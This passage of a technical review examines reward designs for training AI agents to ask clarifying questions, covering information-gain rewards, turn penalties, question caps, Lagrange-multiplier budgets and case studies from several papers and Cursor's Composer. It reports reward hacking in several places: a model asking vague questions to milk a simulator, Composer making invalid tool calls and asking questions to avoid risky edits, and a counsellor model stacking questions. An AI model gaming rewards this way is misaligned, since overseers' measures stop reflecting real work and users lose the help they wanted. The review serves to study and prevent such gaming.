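The middle value cancels, as do all the intermediate values when there are more questions. Going from 10% to 40% earns log 4, or 1.39, whether it takes two questions or ten. A reward for information alone therefore gives the model no reason to prefer the shorter conversation. It also rewards asking any question with a positive gain over not asking, even if the gain is tiny and the question annoys the user.

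A reward with no penalty for turns can still reduce the number of questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to question customers on behalf of an agent that handles shop orders and flight bookings. The reward is the change in the log-probability of the customer's true goal, averaged over its tokens, and staying silent earns 0. Training cut the number of times the model stepped in from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. The success rate without any questions was 15.4%.

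The reduction is possible because useless questions received a slightly lower reward than asking nothing. In one example, the model asked a customer to confirm an exchange that the customer had already requested. The reward was −0.05, because the reply added no information and the longer conversation made the goal slightly less probable. A question about the payment method received 0.65. Dividing rewards by their spread can turn even the small loss into a strong training signal.

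This implicit penalty reflects how extra text affects the model's predictions, not how much the customer minds. It may also have made the model stop asking too early. When Deng and colleagues forced the model to ask more, its success rate rose to over 21% at moderate limits, then levelled off or fell.

They also trained a version that maximised the probability of the goal after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it. It stepped in 2.4 times per task, and success fell to 12.8%. This is weaker support for measuring the gain than it appears, because the attempts in a group all start from the same conversation. They share the same probability before the question, which cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The two versions should therefore learn the same thing unless they score silence differently, so the difference in results may come from how they score silence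 or from chance.

Models can also exploit a reward for information. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues' simulated customer responded to any vague question by revealing the next part of its goal. The model soon learned to keep asking whether the customer wanted to add anything else. The researchers fixed this with a stricter simulator that answers such questions with "No, that's all." A penalty per turn would have discouraged the repeated questions, but it would not have discouraged one vague question that drew out everything at once.

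*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the task score to control the same problem. It rewards a turn if the reply changes what the model does next, and gives this reward less weight when the attempts in a group differ in how well they complete the task. Without that adjustment, vague questions became much more common and conversations grew longer. With the turn reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B's average score across the tests fell from 0.455 to 0.312.

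In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions with a reward for winning, a reward for information and a penalty per turn. The information reward counts only increases in the probability of the secret word. This makes training more stable, but gains and losses no longer cancel as described above. If the probability goes from 10% to 40%, back to 10% and up to 40% again, the model receives 2.77 instead of 1.39, so some penalty on length is needed to discourage such detours.

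Auzina and colleagues' comparison model also had a turn penalty, but no reward for information. Adding that reward made the number of questions and the share of repeated ones fall faster, and raised the 4B model's success rate from 24.4% to 33.7%. A weight of 0.1 on the information reward worked best, and training collapsed at 0.5 and above. The researchers varied only this weight, so the best size of the turn penalty remains unknown.

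Short conversations can still contain poor questions. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) compares a reward for reducing uncertainty with one that counts the details a user has specified. The model trained on the count finished in fewer turns, but it asked broad, inconsequential questions and produced worse results. Zhang and colleagues' bonus also counts facts equally, so its balance with the lookahead value is important.

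## Hard caps: limiting agents to a few questions

A developer can limit an agent's questions without training a model or choosing a penalty. The program that runs the agent counts its questions and stops passing them on after a set number. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested such caps on eight existing language models without training any of them, so the results show how these models behave under a cap but not what a model would learn from one.

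The models worked as customer-service agents for an online retailer, an airline, a telephone company and a shopping site. The test had 382 tasks, and the researchers ran every model three times. GPT-5.5 played the customers, who opened with a general request and gave details only when asked. On the shopping site, a customer might ask for "milks & creams" without mentioning diet, package size or price limit.

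### What counts as a question

In this test, a question is a message that asks the customer for an optional clarification, confirmation or reply to a suggestion. Messages that company policy requires, such as identity checks, don't count unless they also contain an optional request. A language model labels the messages. Its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

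The agent's prompt includes the limit from the start. Once the agent has reached it, further questions don't reach the customer, and the program instructs the agent to continue with the information it has. If the agent keeps asking, it gets a standard reply that begins "I'm sorry, I don't have time to answer more questions". If it still persists, it sends the customer a message that it can't make further progress. Outside the shopping site, this happened to the three GPT models about 6% of the time with a cap of one question and 3% with a cap of three.

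Zhang and colleagues also wanted a measure of burden that distinguishes good questions from bad ones. They add up an attention cost over all the questions in a conversation:

attention cost = sum of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

reading effort = 1 − readability ÷ 20

avoidability = 1 − question value ÷ 10

A language model judge scores each question from 0 to 20 for readability and from 0 to 10 for value. A question scores high on value only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the customer can supply it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose marks because the customer had no answer. Each question uses between 1 and 3 units. A question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value uses 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. Asking customers to confirm the only order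 they have placed uses more units than asking them to approve a replacement.

### Results for eight models

The table gives averages over all models and domains. The two capped rows also average over limits of one, two and three questions.

| Policy | Task score (0–100) | Attention cost per conversation | Messages with questions | Question value (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 35.4 | 0 | 0 | – |
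| No limit | 49.4 | 4.4 | 2.84 | 63.5 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 3.7 | 2.43 | 65.7 |
| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 4.6 | 2.91 | 58.6 |
| Capped | 44.7 | 2.1 | 1.39 | 69.4 |
| Capped, with review against memory | 43.9 | 1.8 | 1.24 | 71.7 |

Only the caps substantially reduced the burden on users. The prompt to ask sparingly reduced the attention required of users by 16%, but it also reduced the score gain from asking by roughly the same proportion, so the gain per unit of attention did not improve.

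The next table separates the three caps and compares each with having no limit.

| Cap | Attention cost saved | Points of task score lost | Share of task score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The agents earned 35.4 points without asking anything, and questions added 14 more. A cap of one question removed half of that gain, so keeping 86% to 94% of the score overstates how much of the benefit of asking remained under the caps. The savings also depend on whether one counts required messages, such as identity checks, which came up about three and a half times per conversation. If each of them counts as one unit, the three caps save only 38%, 27% and 17%.

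The averages combine domains with very different results. On the shopping site, a cap of one kept 93% of the gain from asking, since a single message could cover several requirements. In the other three domains, it kept 20% to 35%. A cap of three on the shopping site raised the attention cost by 10%. Refusing questions can't increase their number, so the increase must come from the prompt, where agents may have taken the stated limit as a suggested number of questions.

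Models also differed in how much they gained from each question. At the telephone company, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation without a limit and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked nothing. GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A tight cap hurts a model that asks good questions. Raising GPT-6-Astra's cap in this domain from one question to two added 12.8 points, and allowing a third added another 5.9. For Llama-3.3-70B, which seldom asked questions, a cap of three removed most of the small benefit of asking but saved users little effort.

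The value-of-information gate adapts the method of Dong, Hu and colleagues, in which an assistant asks a question only if its estimated benefit exceeds a threshold. In this test, 82% of the estimates did, so the gate blocked few questions. Zhang and colleagues then gave three GPT models a stricter gate together with the ordinary cap. These agents asked as often as the capped agents without a gate, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower, and at equal attention cost they scored 4.6 points lower on the tasks. The agents' own estimates of a question's value did not correlate with the judge's ratings. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a model to apply the break-even rule itself, though Zhang and colleagues point out that they tested only their own adaptation.

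Reviewing questions against a record of everything the customer has said worked better. Before a question goes out, a second call to the same model checks it against this record and approves, rewrites or blocks it. At the same cap, this lowered the attention cost by 13% and the task score by 0.8 points. Questions with a value of 4 or less became 20% rarer, and those with a value of 8 or more only 5% rarer. Without the record, the questions that remained after review were slightly worse than those asked without review at the same attention cost.

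The review failed on the shopping site, where about 95% of the questions it blocked were about something the customer hadn't mentioned. The reviewer mistook the options on a product page, such as the available waist sizes, for the customer's preference. Zhang and colleagues then required the reviewer to give evidence for every block, and the average score of three GPT models on the site rose from 40.0 to 45.2. Asking too few questions may have been the larger problem there from the start, since even without a limit the agents found out only 31% of what the customers wanted.

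Caps also helped much less in a second test, in which agents searched documents to answer a question and the user remembered 2 to 20 further clues. Caps of one to eight questions cut the attention cost by 16% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a similar test, compared caps of one, two and three questions. It reports that a second question helped every model, a third helped only some, and the ranking of the models changed with the cap. A cap of one favours models that pick the best single question, and larger caps also test whether they can keep asking good ones.

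### Who is better off with a cap

A cap lowers both the task score and the burden, so its value depends on how much the user minds being asked. Zhang and colleagues express this as

utility = task score − λ × attention cost

where λ is the number of points a user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. The capped and the unlimited agent are equally good at

break-even λ = points lost ÷ units of attention saved

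A cap of three lowers the score by 2.8 points and saves about 1.6 units, so it breaks even at 1.8 points per unit. The break-even value is also 1.8 for a cap of two, and it is 2.2 for a cap of one. (With scores from 0 to 1, these are 0.018, 0.018 and 0.022.) A cap is therefore better for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit, and worse for more patient users.

A typical question uses about 1.6 units, so it must raise the score by roughly three points to break even. With task scores from 0 to 1, the equivalent penalty would be about 0.03 per question.

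In the published averages, raising the cap from one to two adds 3.1 points and 0.93 units, or 3.3 points per unit.

| Points the user would give up to avoid one unit | Best policy on average |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.8 | No limit |
| About 1.8 to 3.3 | Cap of two |
| About 3.3 to 5.8 | Cap of one |
| More than about 5.8 | No questions |

A cap of three is missing because, on these averages, either a cap of two or no limit is always at least as good. The thresholds differ between models. At three points per unit, GPT-6-Astra does best with three questions, Grok-4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one.

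Nobody has measured where real customers fall in this table. The results also depend on how the simulated customers are instructed. In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues restored the benchmark's original customer instructions. This reduced GPT-6-Astra's attention cost without a cap by 47%, leaving less for a cap to save. A cap of one question still cut the remaining cost by 39%, with a loss of 2.5 points.

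### What people find tiring

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of transcripts without knowing which policy had produced each one. For each pair, they judged which conversation was more tiring overall and which had the more burdensome questions. In 60 pairs, one agent was limited to one question and the other had no limit. In the other 60, both agents asked the same number of questions but differed in attention cost by at least half a unit. The table shows how often the annotators picked the conversation with the higher attention cost, excluding ties, where chance would give 50%.

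| Pairs | More burdensome questions | More tiring conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Different number of questions | 90.8% | 62.5% |
| Same number of questions | 71.7% | 75.0% |

When the numbers of questions differ, the attention cost and a simple count rank the pairs the same way. A count is therefore a good predictor of which set of questions will seem more burdensome, but a weak one of which conversation will seem more tiring. The annotators read everything, including identity checks, progress updates and the agent's mistakes, and a cap on optional questions removes none of these.

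When both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions, most of the agreement came from question value. Question value alone correctly predicted which conversation was more tiring in 73.6% of cases, compared with 57.3% for reading effort and 56.7% for the number of words in the questions. Reading effort differed little within these pairs, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of it.

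A flat penalty per question doesn't account for this difference in value. A question that only the user can answer and one whose answer is already in the conversation would both lower the reward by, say, 0.05. The useful question can make up for the penalty by improving the task score, but the reward doesn't reflect that people find the needless one more tiring. If the penalty were instead 0.05 per unit of attention cost, a perfectly readable question would lose 0.05 with a value of 10 and 0.10 with a value of 0. CIGAsk's penalty for asking about clear requests comes close to this. The weak result for word counts also suggests that a per-token penalty on questions is a poor measure of how much they annoy people. Tang and colleagues' general formula has separate weights for interrupting the user and for asking.

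Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the attention cost, and a model trained on it could learn to write questions that merely score well with the judge. The human evidence is also thin, because it comes from two people reading transcripts of simulated conversations, and the 75% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

### How a limit becomes a price

A hard cap applies the same limit to every conversation. Suppose that a first question would raise the expected score on one request by 0.30 and a second by 0.20, while a single question would raise it by only 0.02 on another request. With a cap of one, the model asks one question about each request, for a total gain of 0.32. If the limit is instead an average of one question per request, the model can ask two questions about the first request and none about the second, for a total gain of 0.50.

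*LACONIC* (2026) applies the same argument to limits on answer length. Olympiad problems need more tokens than simple arithmetic, and a limit on the average length lets a model use more tokens on the harder problems.

A charge of 0.15 per question would lead to the same choices as the average limit, since only the first two questions about the first request gain more than that. Any charge between 0.10 and 0.20 would do. This is an instance of a general rule. To maximise the average score S while keeping the average number of questions n at or below a limit d, one can maximise

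average S − λ × (average n − d)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. For any given λ, the part λ × d is a constant and doesn't affect what the model should do. What remains is S − λ × n, the usual reward with a question charge of λ. Every limit that actually restricts the model therefore has a matching price, and the trainer doesn't need to know it beforehand. After each batch of conversations, the program updates it:

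new λ = old λ + η × (average questions in the batch − d)

Here η is the step size, and the penalty λ never drops below zero. If the model asks too many questions, λ rises until asking falls to the limit, and if the model stays under the limit, λ falls, possibly to zero.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, used this rule in a system that showed people products and took comments in plain language. The limit was on recommendations that contradicted an earlier comment, not on questions. A second network detected these contradictions, and the penalty for them started at zero, rose when there were too many and fell when there were few.

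Rajput and Vogelstein apply the rule to clarifying questions. Their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, writes short programs from descriptions that are ambiguous, contradictory or cut off, and GPT-4o-mini answers its questions. They set η to 0.1, so with a limit of 0.75, a batch that averages 0.95 questions raises λ by 0.02. The limit applies only during training. They trained separate models for seven limits from 0 to 2, with two runs for each of the three limits in the table.

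| Limit on average questions | Questions asked in the test | Share of program tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

With a limit of 0.75, the model asked 9% to 16% fewer questions than before training, and its test pass rate rose by 6 to 7 percentage points. Its questions also improved. For example, when a description breaks off after "return the sum of squared", the untrained model asks what to do with an empty list, while a trained one asks what the task is.

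At limits of 1.5 and 2 questions, the penalty on questions stayed at zero, and the models still became more accurate. Ordinary training therefore accounts for much of the gain in accuracy, while the penalty accounts for the smaller number of questions. The experiment didn't measure burden, so it can't support Rajput and Vogelstein's conclusion that beyond a certain limit, the burden of another question outweighs its benefit. The looser limits also had no effect on training, so the experiment doesn't show what more questions would have achieved.

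The penalty on questions can also fail to enforce the limit. In the test, the model with a limit of 0.25 averaged 0.42 questions, and the one with a limit of zero kept asking questions. Training lasted only 80 rounds of 32 conversations, which may have been too short. The training update also leaves out the marker at the start of each turn that labels it a question or an answer, so the penalty affects the decision to ask only indirectly, through weights the model also uses to write the question.

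With an adjustable penalty, the developer doesn't have to search for the right value but still has to choose a limit on questions. A limit of three questions for every four requests is easier to discuss with a customer than a penalty of 0.03. But if twice as many requests become ambiguous, a model held to the same average has to leave more of them unclarified, whereas a fixed penalty would let it ask more questions. All of Rajput and Vogelstein's descriptions were defective, so their results don't show how a model under such a limit would divide its questions between clear and unclear requests.

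Rajput and Vogelstein divide the task rewards and the question counts by their respective spreads before combining them. This protects the learned λ from the cancellation that affects penalties under GRPO, but it also means that λ isn't a penalty in points of accuracy and can't simply be copied into another system's reward.

### Putting the remaining budget in the prompt

A model trained for one limit has to be retrained for another. Two papers from autumn 2026 avoid this by training one model on many budgets and stating the current budget in the prompt, much as Google's steerable policy does with prices. Their budgets limit searches, steps, calls to other programs or tokens, but not questions to users.

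Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained Qwen3.5 models with four and nine billion parameters to complete everyday requests by writing code. At every turn, the prompt gives the total budget and what is left of it. They compared eleven training objectives, which differ mainly in what happens when an attempt goes over budget. Some of them, for an attempt that would otherwise earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, are:

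| Rule | Right answer, over budget | Wrong answer, within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the attempt at the limit | Can't occur | 0 |
| No reward over budget | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed negative reward over budget | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty that rises with the share of attempts over budget, up to 1 | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |

The models generally kept to their budgets best with the fixed negative reward. A penalty that grows smoothly with the amount over budget most often gave the highest success within a particular budget. Combining a learned penalty for going over budget with a second one for the size of the excess came closest to the best method on average. Lamb and colleagues argue for keeping over-budget attempts in training, because the model can learn from them how to solve a task when successes within the budget are rare.

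The choice of rule would matter for questions to users in a way it doesn't for tokens. Under the fixed negative reward, a wrong answer within the limit scores higher than a right answer after one question too many, and few users would agree with that ranking. A hard cap during deployment makes the extra question impossible, but training could still allow it with a penalty.

Lamb and colleagues also learn a separate Lagrange multiplier for each budget, because if one limit covers the average over all budgets, a model can exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying under generous ones. A clarifying agent would need separate multipliers too if it serves users with different levels of patience. Otherwise it could meet its overall average by questioning people who want no questions and asking too few of those who don't mind.

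*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gradually removes reminders of the remaining budget during training. Its method, AnySearch, trains a model to answer factual questions with a limited number of web-style searches of Wikipedia. In the first phase, the prompt shows the remaining budget at each turn, and the budget shrinks from five searches to one. In the second, the model sees only the total budget at the start, as it will in use. On one set of questions, the model's accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, although it had never trained with more than five. The strongest comparison model levelled off at around 37%.

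AnySearch's reward for saving searches could be useful for clarifying questions too. An attempt gets this reward only if its answer is correct, and the amount depends on the share of the search budget left over. The reward's weight rises with the share of attempts at the same question that are correct, so the model learns to search less on easy questions and mainly learns to get the answer right on hard ones. When the weight was fixed at its maximum, accuracy on one test fell from 37.5% to 35.4%. A flat penalty for each clarifying question, by contrast, is just as large on requests that the model usually gets wrong.

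### A doctor with a limited number of turns

Medical consultation is one area where developers have trained a model to question people under a stated limit. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to interview a simulated patient and then give a diagnosis and a recommendation. Their system is called DoctorAgent-RL. Each training conversation has a random limit of between 2 and 10 turns, and after every turn the model gets a reminder of how many are left. The rewards are:

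| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and recommendation | Up to 5 each, by word overlap with the correct ones |
| Patient answers a question | +1 |
| Patient refuses to answer | −2 |
| Question breaks the required format | −2 |
| No diagnosis within the allowed turns | −5 |

The model earns a point for every question the patient answers, even if the answer reveals nothing useful. With ten turns, it could ask nine questions before giving a diagnosis and earn 9 points for the questions alone, almost as much as for a perfect diagnosis and recommendation. The interview then ends mainly because of the turn limit, and the penalty of 5 makes sure that the model stops in time.

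This may explain what happened when Feng and colleagues trained a version with the same limit in every conversation. Its score was only 1.2% lower when the test used that limit. But it kept to the number of turns from training even when the prompt stated a different limit, and they consider this impractical for real use. Varying the limit during training taught the model to pay attention to the stated limit.

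With the full method, scores rose quickly over the first few turns and then more slowly, presumably because patients had less left to add. The trained model took more turns than most of the other models and had the highest average score, 53.9 out of 100. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that all its questions were worthwhile. The reward for each answered question is a simpler explanation for the long interviews, and they didn't test the model without that reward.

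They also tested the model on 20 real patients with 15 common conditions. Its diagnosis exactly matched the correct one in 70% of cases. Professional evaluators rated its questions highly, but the trial didn't vary the turn limit, so it can't show how many of them were necessary.

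## Cursor's Composer: what happened when asking was free

Most developers use simulated users to train models to ask clarifying questions, and test the models with real people only afterwards, if at all. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, trains its coding model Composer on its customers' reactions. At one point the reward made asking a question safer than making a risky edit, and the model began to ask questions instead of writing code. Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had bought it (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026).

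### Training on customers

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the method in March 2026, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. One round works as follows:

1. Customers use the current version of the model, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. An update adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests and releases it if it is no worse than the last one.

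A round takes about five hours, so customers can get several new versions in a day. Because rounds are this short, the model learns from conversations that it or a nearly identical version produced. The feedback is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of it.

Jackson and colleagues use real customers because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. They also expect real users to be harder to fool, because a customer who wants working code will notice cheating that would earn a higher score in a simulation.

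### How a question became a way out

The model still learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

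Clarifying questions exposed a similar flaw in the reward. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor wants the model to ask about ambiguous requests, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant "the incentive never reverses". Without a change, the editing rate would have dropped steeply. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate.

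They give neither the old formula nor the new one. They also don't say how large the fall was, how long it lasted, how often the model asked questions, or whether any of those questions helped. The case is good evidence that this failure can happen in a real product, but it doesn't show how large a penalty would prevent it.

Composer's case also differs from CIGAsk's training on the answer score alone, where questions were free but stayed rare. CIGAsk's conversations ended in a scored answer whether or not the model had asked anything, while Composer could remove the risk of a bad score by asking. Some of the questions presumably annoyed real customers, but their annoyance evidently didn't lower the reward enough to stop the model from asking.

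The success measures could also hide the problem. In a live comparison, Jackson and colleagues found that real-time training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. To test the software around its models, Cursor uses a similar measure called "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals. A model that avoids risky edits will score better on any measure that covers only the edits it made, so the number of edits has to be reported alongside the score.

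### An illustration: edit or ask

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. If the user keeps the edit with probability p, editing earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is negative whenever p is below 50%, so asking earns more than attempting the edit, however clear the request. A precise report of a very hard bug might give p = 40%. Trying to fix it earns −0.2 on average and asking earns 0, even if no answer could help. After the user replies, p is still 40%, so asking again still earns more than trying the fix.

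With a charge of c per question, the model edits when 2p − 1 > −c, so the threshold becomes

p = (1 − c) ÷ 2

A penalty of 0.05 for asking lowers the threshold from 50% to 47.5%, and a penalty of 0.20 lowers it to 40%. The penalty makes the model more likely to proceed without asking on both clear and ambiguous requests, because the reward still doesn't account for the value of the answer.

Suppose the question instead shares the reward of the edit that follows it. If p₀ is the chance that the user keeps an immediate edit and p₁ the chance after an answer, asking pays only if

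2 × (p₁ − p₀) > c

which is the break-even rule on a scale from −1 to +1. The table applies the three rewards to four kinds of request.

| Request | p₀ | p₁ | Edit at once | Ask, free | Ask, charge of 0.05 | Ask, later edit credited, charge of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and clear | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Hard but clear | 40% | 40% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Slightly ambiguous | 60% | 90% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
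| Very ambiguous | 40% | 80% | −0.20 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.55 |

The small penalty alone doesn't change any of the four choices. With or without it, the model asks a pointless question about the hard bug and skips a useful one about the slightly ambiguous request. Crediting the later edit corrects both mistakes.

This works only if an edit follows. Suppose half the users give up when the model asks about the hard bug, and an abandoned conversation scores 0. Asking then has an expected score of 0.5 × (−0.20) − 0.05 = −0.15, which is better than −0.20, so the model again has an incentive to ask in order to avoid the edit. Scoring an abandoned conversation like a rejected edit would remove that incentive, but it could penalize the model when a user leaves for an unrelated reason.

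Cursor could probably credit questions this way, since users usually react within an hour of an edit. Its simulated training already does something similar. When a task grows too long, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary, and the final reward applies to all the text in the chain, including the summaries (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). It is unknown whether Cursor's fix for the questions works like this.

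The same arithmetic worked as intended for Tab, an older Cursor model that suggests the next change while a developer types. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Tab should then make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the reduction came from ones they would have rejected. A score of 0 suits Tab's silence because the developer just keeps typing, but it doesn't suit a question from Composer, which takes up the user's time and leaves the work undone.

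### What a charge would do in Cursor's training

In simulated training, Cursor doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so a question charge would keep its size, unlike under standard GRPO.

The reward there also includes a length penalty, based on a weighted total x of several kinds of token, tool calls and turns:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k × (1 − q))

The constants k and q set how quickly the curve flattens. If k is 1, q is 0.5 and x counts only turns, the first turn adds 0.83 to the penalty and the tenth adds 0.31. Cursor reasons that people notice extra work more on a quick task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. In CAVEN, by contrast, the household robot's penalty rose from one request to the next. Cursor's curve may suit an agent's own steps better than its questions, since a tenth question probably bothers the user at least as much as the first.

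Cursor separately tests how the model handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only wanted an answer. Both tests are useful after a change to the reward, because a penalty that restores the editing rate could easily make the model edit when it shouldn't.

### Several questions in one message

A model can get around a penalty or cap on turns by putting all its questions in one message. AskBench encourages this by giving a higher reward for covering every missing detail at once. Its judge, as Zhao and colleagues explain, labels each whole message as either a question or a final answer, so five questions in one message use one turn.

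*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) trains a model to find the object a user means in an image, and its efficiency reward has the same weakness. The reward divides the number of questions that narrowed the list of candidates by the number of turns, and uses a single count for questions and turns. Suppose the model asks three questions in separate messages, leaving four of eight candidates after the first, still four after the second, and two after the third. Two of the three turns helped, so the score is 0.67. If the model asks all three questions in one message, the list shrinks from eight to two in a single turn and the score is 1, even though one of the questions was useless.

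Penalizing each question removes the advantage of packing questions together, but it ignores the real benefit of interrupting the user only once. A developer could combine the two penalties. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Charge | One question | Three questions, one message | Three questions, three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 per message | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 per question | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
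| 0.03 per message and 0.01 per question | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Which one fits depends on the conversation. Someone looking for a restaurant can give a price and an occasion in one reply, and one group of PPP's simulated users wanted all questions together. But if the second question depends on the answer to the first, asking both at once makes the user do unnecessary work.

### A penalty that appears during training

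Models also pack several questions into one turn when extra turns aren't penalized. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as a clinical counsellor. Its reward came from a second model that predicts which of two replies a psychologist would prefer. As training continued, the reward kept rising while the quality of the counselling, measured by a separate test, began to fall.

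Their method, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores. It looks for flaws in the replies that the reward model favours, and describes each flaw precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply. A proposal needs evidence from at least two of the 16 conversations in the sample, and a further check rejects it if an existing penalty already covers the flaw. At most one new penalty enters the list each time. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list, and the reward becomes

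R = preference score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

When one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, the reward model predicts that a psychologist would prefer it 62% of the time. Adding a second question still raises the overall reward if the predicted preference for the longer version is above 62%.

In the first run, the model wrote one reply to an existing conversation. The penalty for "stacked multi-part questions", the fifth of 20 penalties, was added at step 37 of 200. Stacking then became much less common but never disappeared, and the penalty stayed until the end of the run.

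In a second run, the model held conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. A penalty for excessive stacked follow-up questions was again included, as the fourth of 13 penalties. Baldo and colleagues don't report at which step it was added or how often the model stacked questions before and after. Counselling scores stayed high with the full list of penalties and fell without it, but no run used this penalty alone.

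The penalty also has a gap in the second run, because the preference scores are averaged over the replies while each penalty applies only once per conversation. Suppose stacking raises the score of a reply by 0.6. Stacking in one reply out of four raises the average by 0.15 and incurs a penalty of 0.5, for a net loss of 0.35. Stacking in all four raises the average by 0.6 for the same penalty, so the model gains 0.1. A penalty for each stacked reply, averaged in the same way as the scores, would remove this advantage.

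The discovery is less independent than it looks, because the instructions to the model that proposes penalties already list "stacking multiple questions" as a typical flaw. But the reward model's preference for stacked questions seems persistent. Baldo and colleagues retrained it with about 15,000 extra comparisons that favoured replies without the known flaws, and the new version still led to a penalty for asking two or more distinct questions in one turn, and then a second in almost the same words.

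Counting questions is also harder than counting messages. After training with the penalties, one of the model's replies contains two questions, what losing control "looked like" and then what the person did, said or felt, which arguably count as one. The list has a separate penalty for a single question that offers a choice of answers, because it steers the patient towards the counsellor's own interpretations. But some of PPP's simulated users accepted only multiple-choice questions, so a definition written for counselling could penalise the kind of question a software developer wants.

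Dynalize would probably have missed the problem at Cursor. Its judge is given one reply and the conversation before it, and a question that postpones a risky edit can look reasonable in that context. Cursor's problem appeared in the editing rate across many conversations.
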